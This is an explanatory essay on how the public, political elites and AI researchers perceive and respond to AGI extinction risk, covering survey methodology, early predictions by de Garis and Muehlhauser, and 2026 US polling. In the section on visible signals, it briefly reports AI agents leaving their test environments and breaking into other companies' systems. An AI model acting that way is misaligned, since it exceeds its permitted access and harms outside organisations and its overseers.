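# How the Public, Political Elites and Technical Communities React to the Risk of AGI, and Why They Differ

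## The question, the three groups and what counts as a reaction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible think it could cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. In May 2023, many of the best-known people in the field signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

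If people come to believe that AGI may soon exist and may be dangerous, will ordinary citizens, those who govern and those who build the technology respond alike? Researchers have studied this with opinion polls, surveys of AI researchers and, less often, surveys of officials, mostly in the United States and Britain. Their results are hard to compare because they defined human-level AI and "experts" differently, and often measured what people believe without asking what they would do about it.

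### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field, so it is a higher bar than AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them.

People can fear existential risk from AI without expecting AGI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that increasingly capable systems could conceivably lead to extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away may therefore still fear AI, while someone who expects it in five years may look forward to it.

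Survey researchers define human-level AI in different ways. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told 111 AI experts that AGI meant systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists", whatever else those systems could do. The research group AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI in its large surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define this as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider only whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

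A system could design drugs better than any living chemist but be unable to fold laundry or wire a house. Field would count it as AGI, but it would fall well short of high-level machine intelligence.

Even that second label has changed meaning. Müller and Bostrom (2016) had earlier used it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* for a lower standard, which AI Impacts' first survey deliberately raised, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) then used it with another meaning in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the American public.

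| Survey | Term | What machines must do | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | High-level machine intelligence | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 170 experts, 2012–13 |
| Grace and colleagues | High-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 |
| Zhang and Dafoe | High-level machine intelligence | Almost all tasks that matter to today's economy, better than the median person | 2,000 US adults, 2018 |
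| Field | AGI | STEM research, better than the best human scientists | 111 AI experts |

The survey by Grace and colleagues is an unusually direct test of how much wording alone can change a forecast. Besides the question about every task, they asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which they called full automation of labor. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years.

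The AI Impacts team does not know why. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series of questions on particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Whatever the cause, a change of wording moved the answers of one population by about seven decades. So when members of the public and AI researchers answer differently worded questions and their dates differ by ten or twenty years, the gap may come entirely from the wording.

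Superintelligence raises the same difficulty. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reproduces the wording of Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". That is a much lower standard than surpassing humans in nearly every field.

### The three groups and their borders

The general public is the adult population of a country, as pollsters sample it. Political elites are the people who make or directly shape public policy: elected officials, senior civil servants, military officers and their advisers. The technical community is the people who research or build AI in universities and companies. It includes AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems from doing harm, and company leaders.

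"Elite" here refers to position, not ability or wealth, and covers a wide range of people. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 1,028 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 2023. Of these, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half did not feel well enough informed to make one. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, of whom 87% had served in the US government and more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Both groups count as political elites, but we can't assume that a finding about one applies to the other.

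Some people belong to more than one group. Sorting them by the role in which they act or answer questions causes the least trouble.

When the chief executive of an AI company also advises a president, the executive's decision to train a larger model is an act of the technical community, and helping to draft an executive order is an act of the political elite. If a survey allows only one category, the technical community fits better, because the executive's job and fortune are there. A legislator with a computer science degree belongs to the political elite because the legislator controls a vote. The degree may well affect that vote, but it counts as part of the mix of backgrounds within the group.

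A safety researcher at an AI company belongs to the technical community, even if a colleague there has the opposite reaction. In Field's sample, safety researchers rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated far more firmly than academics or industry engineers did, so an average for "AI experts" depends on how many safety researchers it includes.

The public includes the other two groups, so a civil servant who answers a poll is counted as a member of the public. Officials are too few to matter in a sample of two thousand, but the overlap is larger for people with technical skills. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, 58% of respondents with computer science or programming experience supported developing AI, against 31% of the rest. Their sample of the public therefore already included many people who lean the way technologists do.

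The national security survey is itself a border case, since its 111 respondents include academic and technical specialists alongside officials and officers.

### Belief, worry, salience and action

People can react to a risk in four ways: believing it is real, worrying about it, giving it priority over other concerns, and acting on it. Political scientists use "salience" to mean the priority people give an issue without being prompted. Commentators on AI often treat the four reactions as one, and a headline that the public "fears" AI could be based on evidence of any of them.

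Imagine a pharmacy manager in Ohio named Marion. She puts the chance that AI could wipe out humanity this century at one in five, and she sincerely says this worries her very much. But when an open-ended question asks her to name the country's most important problems, she mentions rent, the price of insulin and the state of her son's school, and she votes on those issues. She has never written to her representative about AI, and she uses a chatbot to draft the staff schedule. A pollster who asked only the first two questions would correctly record her as alarmed, while a campaign manager who looked only at her priorities and votes would correctly see no reason to mention AI to her.

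Researchers can also think a catastrophe is possible without naming it as their main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 to write down their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Yet in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

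The two results are compatible. A researcher who thinks extinction has a one-in-ten chance and misinformation is a certainty may sensibly write down misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's interest in long-term dangers. It shows that most researchers don't put extinction first, but not how likely they think extinction is. The figure also slightly understates concern about runaway systems, because the team coded worries about alignment and control, another 4%, under a separate heading.

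AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey method contains an even clearer example of belief without salience. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times, gave a median 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts offers this as evidence that worried researchers did not inflate the result, and on that point it is persuasive. But an estimate from someone who has hardly considered the subject is a weak sort of belief, and it is unlikely to change what that person does.

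Among officials, the gap tends to appear later, between treating the risk as a priority and acting on it. In the national security survey, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they found acceptable. The foreword, by a retired air force general and the head of the institute that ran the survey, describes the gap between judgment and action as the finding that underlies all the others. Some of that gap may have little to do with conviction, since an official can judge a risk intolerable but have no authority to reduce it.

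A reaction is what a group does about a risk, as distinct from the opinion it reports. Votes, protests, laws and resignations are all reactions. A company that keeps building a product it believes might be catastrophic has also reacted to the risk. Citizens can vote or march but cannot halt a training run, as an executive can within days, so it is fairer to measure each group's actions against what it could have done. Actions alone do not reveal beliefs, since a legislator may vote for an AI safety bill because of jobs or because party leaders asked.

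### How researchers find their respondents

Pollsters can aim for a representative sample because they know whom they are sampling. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, keeps a panel of randomly selected adults. In August 2024, 5,410 of the 5,961 members it approached took part, a 91% response rate that leaves out everyone who declined to join the panel. Other teams use online volunteers and match them to the census. Zhang and Dafoe weighted the answers that the polling company YouGov collected for them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed 825 Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the sample by sex, age, ethnicity and party.

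O'Donovan and colleagues found no list of AI researchers to sample from, so they identified researchers from 43,325 recent papers in an online repository and emailed 99,516 of them. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives the rate as 4%, which is roughly the share who gave usable responses (4,260). AI Impacts' own 2023 survey had a higher response rate, 15% of about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues. The organization paid respondents, sent many reminders, and said in the invitation only that the subject was the future of AI progress.

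Even a careful choice of venues leaves people out. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the AI Impacts list of venues omits the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored her invitation to take the survey, and suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or more eager to have their voices heard.

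Older surveys show how much the choice of whom to ask can skew a sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 from the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The conference attendees were the most willing to answer and also the most likely to expect human-level machines soon. Field emailed 1,090 people, about a tenth of whom replied, and found most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme.

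The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% before the event began, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The wording differed slightly and the two surveys were two years apart, but much of the tenfold difference must come from who chooses to attend such an event.

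Expert samples are not always skewed towards alarm. AI Impacts checked who had declined its survey and found that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to take part, but those who did take part gave higher estimates of the danger. A more representative sample might have given slightly higher estimates overall. However, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), which compared experts with US voters, acknowledges that there is no way to tell how well a sample represents AI experts without information on their whole population.

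Political elites pose almost the reverse problem, because members of a parliament are easy to identify but hard to reach. Vis and Stolwijk (2021), in *Conducting quantitative studies with the participation of political elites*, describe small populations, busy schedules and staff who control access. They report response rates from 10% in some American surveys of legislators to 90% in a few studies of members of parliament. A study with a low response rate can still be sound if those who refuse resemble those who accept. Researchers can often check this for elected politicians, because their party, gender and length of service are public. Hatz and colleagues took this approach, using weights to correct their random samples of local officials.

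No such record exists for the looser circle of serving and former officials, officers and advisers who deal with AI. According to the foreword to the national security survey, the sample size of just over a hundred was meant to keep the respondents from leaning too far in either direction. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct for who chooses to answer. If people who already worry about AI are more willing to respond, a sample of a thousand will lean as far as one of a hundred. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey. That may have influenced who was willing to answer, but it is no reason to dismiss the answers.

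## Early predictions of how the groups would divide

Well before pollsters paid much attention to AGI, two writers tried to predict how people would react to it. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, expected humanity to split into hostile camps. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked in 2013 whether the world's leaders would handle the arrival of AGI well. Parts of both accounts can now be checked against events since 2023.

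### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

In *The 21st Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) compared the AI researchers of his day with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom, he thought, had considered what splitting the atom would mean for humanity. He accepted that people would also build intelligent machines that obeyed them, but he worried about "artilects" (artificial intellects), machines clever enough to redesign themselves. He thought an artilect would change itself by trial and error, much as evolution changes species, and people would be unable to foresee the results. Any moral code its makers installed might not survive, and artilects might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes.

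De Garis expected that the question of whether to allow such machines would dominate twenty-first-century politics. In 1989 he predicted two camps, one for building artilects and one against. He had added a third camp by the time of his 2005 book and 2008 paper, both called *The Artilect War*.

Cosmists, as the paper calls them, are people who want to build artilects. They think that human concerns seem petty compared with a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and that our species exists to create a higher form of being. Most of them have no religion, so the project gives them something like one. They also argue that because curiosity is in our genes, somebody will build artilects anyway.

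Terrans want to stop Cosmists from building artilects. They mainly fear that artilects will treat humans as pests and wipe them out. They are also repelled by the idea of their children becoming something alien, and they think it selfish of Cosmists to risk everyone else's lives. Cyborgs hope to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. Some believe this would end the conflict, since everyone could become an artilect, but de Garis expected Terrans to see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and a machine.

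De Garis's Terrans and Cosmists would each include members of the public, political elites and the technical community. A nurse, a senator and a programmer could all be Terrans and have Cosmist colleagues. If de Garis was right, a survey that groups people by occupation will not show the most important division.

Two of the arguments he gave to the Cosmists have little to do with values. He argued that once intelligent robots are the world's largest industry, economic momentum will make it very hard to stop their development. Military momentum, he thought, will be stronger still, because the defence ministries of China and the United States cannot let each other get ahead. In the 1990 essay he had already predicted that military powers would keep funding artilects until it was too late, since no world government would exist to enforce a ban. These arguments fit poorly with the rest of his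 theory, because they imply that even a defence official with thoroughly Terran values would fund the machines.

De Garis's own work conflicted with his fears. When he wrote the 2008 paper, he was directing a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 neural-network modules. He also said he feared for his grandchildren, and he described technologists like himself as the community creating the problem.

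De Garis expected the debate to begin among technocrats, who could foresee the problem, and to reach the public as robots grew smarter each year. Political parties would then form around the three positions. As the gap between robots and people narrowed, alarm would become panic, and people would start assassinating the heads of AI companies and burning robot factories. Terrans would plan a first strike, because they could win only if they acted before artilects became too powerful. Cosmists would read the Terrans' arguments and arm themselves in advance.

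De Garis thought the resulting war would kill billions. He got this figure by extending a curve from the Napoleonic Wars (1 million dead) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) to the late twenty-first century. Three wars, each picked for its size, cannot support such a forecast, and the curve contains no information about AI.

His evidence about opinion came from his own lectures. At the end he usually asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe us out. The votes usually split between 40/60 and 60/40, and he concluded that such an even division would make the war more bitter.

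The votes don't support that conclusion. De Garis noticed that most people, like him, were both awed by artilects and horrified at the prospect of war. Ambivalent people who have to answer yes or no may well split evenly, but they are unlikely to go to war over the question. His listeners had also chosen to attend a talk on the subject, like the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk.

### Parties, movements and violence since 2023

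The debate has certainly spread beyond technocrats, at least in the United States. Birnbaum and Allison reported in *Data centres to deepfakes* in June 2026 that AI had become a major issue in that year's congressional elections, though voters mostly complained about electricity bills and feared for their jobs. In November, American communities voted on roughly 45 measures about the data centres that run AI, and passed about 33 restrictions. Landes wrote in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the main reasons were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A Terran would have voted for the same restrictions, but few of these voters seem to have been thinking about human survival.

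American politics has produced no notable Cosmist or Terran party. Instead, the two sides have funded candidates from the existing parties. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 to oppose tight regulation. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic then gave $20 million to a rival group that supports tight regulation. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future is bipartisan, and that a Democrat and a Republican, both former members of Congress, founded the network to which the rival group belongs.

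De Garis predicted that his camps would cut across occupations, and this division does run through the AI industry. But it also runs through the existing parties, whereas he expected new parties to form around the camps. His description of the camps fits even less well. Anthropic builds some of the most advanced AI in the world while funding a campaign to restrict it, so it belongs in neither camp. One of Leading the Future's first advertisements didn't mention AI directly. It praised a Texas candidate for promoting investment in American technology in the race to beat China, which resembles the economic and military momentum de Garis described, not a wish to build gods.

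The division may also be turning into an ordinary party dispute. After the November elections, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* (Riccardi) described Democrats who hoped to make AI their party's issue because President Trump opposes regulation. Some Republicans, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, have distanced themselves from Trump's position. If the Democrats succeed, many voters may adopt their party's view of AI.

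The Terran position has supporters among the public, political elites and technical communities, while Cyborgs have played little part in the dispute. Since 2023, MIRI (2024) has tried to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which is close to the ban de Garis imagined in 1989. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, though both bills remain in committee. Campaign groups such as Stop AI and Pause AI recruit from the public.

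People have also attacked or threatened those who promote AI. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate on fire but injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at the company's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building.

The suspect had written about "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint cited in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (2026) alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* that he was carrying a document that called for the killing of AI executives. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that investigators were looking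 for a woman who might have helped him. He pleaded not guilty, according to Ellis, Elinson and Li's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), which also described several threats against employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* found no demonstrable ties between the attacks.

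De Garis predicted violence against company heads, but he expected it to come after parties had formed and panic had spread, as a step towards organised war. The organised opponents of AI have so far rejected violence. Common Dreams' *Suspect Arrested After Molotov Cocktail Thrown at Home of OpenAI CEO* (2026) reports that Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home. One of the group's founders said the suspect had once asked on its online forum whether he could discuss violence, and that he never came back after the moderators told him this would get him banned.

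Some critics still blame the campaigners. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that their rhetoric always had the potential to cause violence. The allegations against the Texan, if true, give this some support, because he would have reasoned much as de Garis's Terrans do, that the stakes justify killing. But many people believe that AI could cause human extinction, and nearly all of them respond peacefully, by writing, lobbying or marching. De Garis left out peaceful opposition, and his predicted path to war depends on it being rare.

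### The argument for hope

Muehlhauser's question concerned only the people in charge. He had several reasons to worry. Leaders had mishandled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. Many people who had thought AI was close had not taken safety very seriously, and AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare. For the sake of argument, he also set out a case for optimism. Its basic structure came from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, who did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument himself. In a slightly different order from his, it has three premises:

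1. Visible signals will probably come before human-level AI.
2. If visible signals come, elites will probably take safety measures.
3. If elites take safety measures, they will navigate the creation of AI just fine.

The case for expecting visible signals was that new ideas in AI often take years of small improvements to produce results, that performance in vision, speech and games had mostly risen smoothly, and that tests of human-level performance would attract more notice as AI approached that level. Muehlhauser replied that he put the chance of no visible signals above 10%.

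Leaders had acted on the risk of asteroid strikes and were devoting large resources to climate change. They also had a selfish reason to take safety measures on AI, since a catastrophe would kill them too. Muehlhauser objected that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning.

Finally, the argument gave several reasons to think the measures would be enough. Leaders could find the best experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes. The easiest AI designs to build might also be easy to control, early AI systems could help solve safety problems, and arms races could be overcome. Muehlhauser thought the measures would probably be insufficient, but he published only rough objections and did not develop this one.

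Each premise can be likely without the conclusion being likely. Suppose the chance of signals is 90%, the chance of safety measures given signals is 80%, and the chance that those measures suffice is 70%. The chance of all three is then about 50%. These figures are only illustrative, and things could also go well by some other route. Muehlhauser's own answer, in a follow-up called *Elites and AI*, was "probably not".

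That follow-up collected other people's opinions, which he warned were not a representative sample. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the optimists, expected people to meet each hard control problem only after slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so they could learn as they went. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, pictured leaders scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down, probably too late to matter.

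### What the historical cases could show

To gather evidence rather than rely on opinion, MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to study how policy-makers had handled comparable problems. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* reported his first results in September 2013.

Sinick and Muehlhauser listed six features of AGI that a useful comparison should share. The threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time, when the world has little experience of it. Dealing with it may require difficult global coordination and a lot of careful work in advance. Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem, and failure would be a global disaster.

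| Case | Evidence cited | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Scientific reports and estimates of the damage | Too different from AGI to teach much |
| 2008 financial crisis | One book, by a former Federal Reserve vice chairman | A small reason for concern |
| Geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids | Estimates of losses | Far too small to compare |
| Eradication of smallpox | Death tolls and vaccination costs | Only somewhat similar |
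| Chemicals that deplete the ozone layer | The first 100 pages of one book | Possibly a swift success, but needs more study |
| Cuban missile crisis | A list of leaders' decisions | Many poor decisions, but needs more study |
| Cyberwarfare | Conflicting expert views | None |

The argument for hope had included spending on climate change as a sign that leaders respond to danger, while Muehlhauser had counted climate change among their failures. Sinick thought it was weak evidence for either view, because the worst harm would fall on poor people in poor countries and leaders had much less personal reason to prevent it than they would with AGI.

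Sinick found more evidence in the financial crisis. It hurt a wide range of people, including many in power, who nonetheless failed to recognise the problem and prevent it. Some key figures were overconfident and ignored warnings about unlikely disasters, and some risks went unaddressed because they fell outside every agency's remit. But Sinick had read just one book on the subject, and he called the crisis only a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would manage AI successfully.

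MIRI drew no confident conclusions from these cases. It later commissioned a much deeper study from Katja Grace, who went on to lead the AI Impacts surveys. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarised her 72-page study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw nuclear weapons years in advance and tried to reduce the danger. His case is directly relevant to how warnings pass from the technical community to political elites.

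In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible. Roosevelt's government set up an advisory committee, but Grace found that it did not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Szilárd had also persuaded fellow physicists to withhold sensitive results. That effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper, and several powers began nuclear programmes after he published it. A warning can therefore reach a head of state and have little effect, and one scientist's refusal can end a group's effort to withhold dangerous research.

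### Which premises have held

The premise about visible signals has held. For example, BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported that OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. These limited incidents served as a warning, much as Christiano had expected. However, Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, and nobody noticed it until the company reviewed its records, so a signal can occur months before it becomes visible.

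The premise about safety measures has held only in a weak sense. Governments have responded to some signals. In June 2026, for example, American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw a model over cybersecurity concerns, then let it return about two weeks later. But the White House still prefers voluntary commitments to binding safety rules. The premise set no minimum strength for the measures, so almost any response would satisfy it. It also implied that elites would act together, but OpenAI's president and Anthropic have paid for opposing campaigns.

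Nobody can yet judge whether the measures will be enough, because the hardest test would come with AGI itself. But one of the supporting reasons already looks doubtful. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both won Nobel prizes in 2024. Hinton had left Google the year before and begun to warn about AI. Hassabis leads Google's attempt to build AGI, although he has signed a warning about extinction from AI. A leader who followed the Nobel rule would learn that the danger is serious, but would see the two laureates respond to it in conflicting ways.

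## What the general public says and does about AGI

De Garis could only poll the people who came to his lectures. Professional pollsters now ask similar questions of samples meant to represent the whole United States, and three did so within a month in autumn 2026. One found that 73% of Americans were concerned about humanity's survival, another that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of its destruction, and the third that 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

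### Three polls in a month

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for the news site Politico between 13 and 15 September. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down together. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% thought the risk was very small or nonexistent, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

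Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, asking how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% had little or no concern.

Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post between 9 and 13 October, using a randomly recruited panel. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's account, reports that 33% saw a high risk of the growth of AI leading to human extinction. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

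| Poll | What people rated | Strongest answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63%, with "moderate" added |
| Quinnipiac | Their concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% "very concerned" | 73%, with "somewhat concerned" added |
| ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | 33% |

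One person could give all three answers without changing her mind. Marion, the imaginary pharmacy manager, thinks there is a one in five chance that AI could wipe out humanity. She would tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned, because people worry about unlikely events when the stakes are high enough. She might well tell Politico that the risk was moderate and ABC that it was not high. She would then count towards the 73% and the 63% but not the 33%.

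The share of respondents who chose the strongest answer varies by only five points across the three polls. The headlines differ mostly because two of the polls added in the next-strongest answer and the third did not. The close match may be partly luck, since being very concerned about a danger isn't the same as thinking it likely. Still, "about a third of Americans are seriously alarmed" fits all three polls better than any of the headlines.

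The choice of verb probably matters too. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* survival, and a person can agree with that and still expect people to overcome the threat. YouGov asked in March 2025 about AI causing the end of the human race, and only 37% were concerned, according to a Future of Life Institute summary. Eighteen months of news separate the two polls, so wording can't explain all of the gap.

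Earlier questions in a poll can also influence the answers. In 2023 YouGov redesigned its question after criticism. The new version first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and asked about concern only if the respondent had not called that impossible. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction. YouGov wanted to avoid leading respondents to assume the danger was real, or making them more negative about AI by first asking about a pause.

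Changes like these make trends hard to read. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that in a May 2023 Quinnipiac poll, 54% of Americans said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. The September 2026 figure for concern was 19 points higher, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 2023 question made people choose between threat and help, while the 2026 question let them be concerned about the threat and hopeful about everything else.

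Party made some difference in the Politico and ABC polls. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain. ABC found a wider gap on its stricter question, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

Many of the 73% concerned about survival may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than AGI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Someone worried about terrorists or hostile governments would want different safeguards from someone who fears the machines themselves.

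### What people want done

Quinnipiac asked people which of four options American AI companies should take on the pace of development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

*ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper *Cumhuriyet*, reports on a Politico poll that offered respondents two positions instead of four. One was that AI is already good enough and companies should suspend development to reduce the risks. The other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring major benefits. Respondents favoured suspension by 48% to 31%, with 22% unsure. Harris voters favoured it by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%.

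More people supported a pause in the Politico poll than supported stopping in Quinnipiac's, probably because Politico didn't offer "slow down" as an option. Respondents who wanted a slower pace had to choose between pausing, continuing, or saying they didn't know.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours binding safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and had them choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%.

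Support for the same ban therefore fell by 42 points when respondents were offered a better alternative. The institute interprets the first result more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This is close to a ban, but respondents could only agree or disagree, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they are offered no alternative. Legislators usually choose between rival proposals, so the questions that offered two options are probably a better guide to what voters would accept.

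The same caution applies to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a much-quoted survey of 2,000 adults from that autumn. In it, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions with people who never would. The institute reported the two groups separately for expert-level AI, where 40% wanted a halt until there was proof of safety and 17% wanted it never to exist. Only 5% wanted either technology as quickly as possible.

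The institute is a campaigning organisation with a stake in the result, and it gave respondents short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI before asking about them. Unfamiliar terms need explaining, but a sponsor's explanation can sway people. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm with different interests, got similar results when it asked 1,000 registered voters in September 2026 about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The institute's 64% therefore doesn't seem to be a product of its sponsorship.

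*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a poll in which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked simpler questions. In it, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said this about competing with China, although Trump gives that as his main reason for refusing to slow AI development.

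Polls conflict on which generation is more worried about AI. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and in the ABC poll 65% of under-30s called AI bad for society, against 53% of people aged 40 and over. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, against 73% of those 65 and over. The polls asked different questions and recruited differently. The institute used people who had signed up to online panels and gave less weight to those who failed its attention checks. Ipsos recruited at random for the ABC poll, so its result on age deserves more trust.

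### How much it weighs with voters

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026), who analyses polls for the magazine The Argument, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought this likely and didn't rank AI as an important issue.

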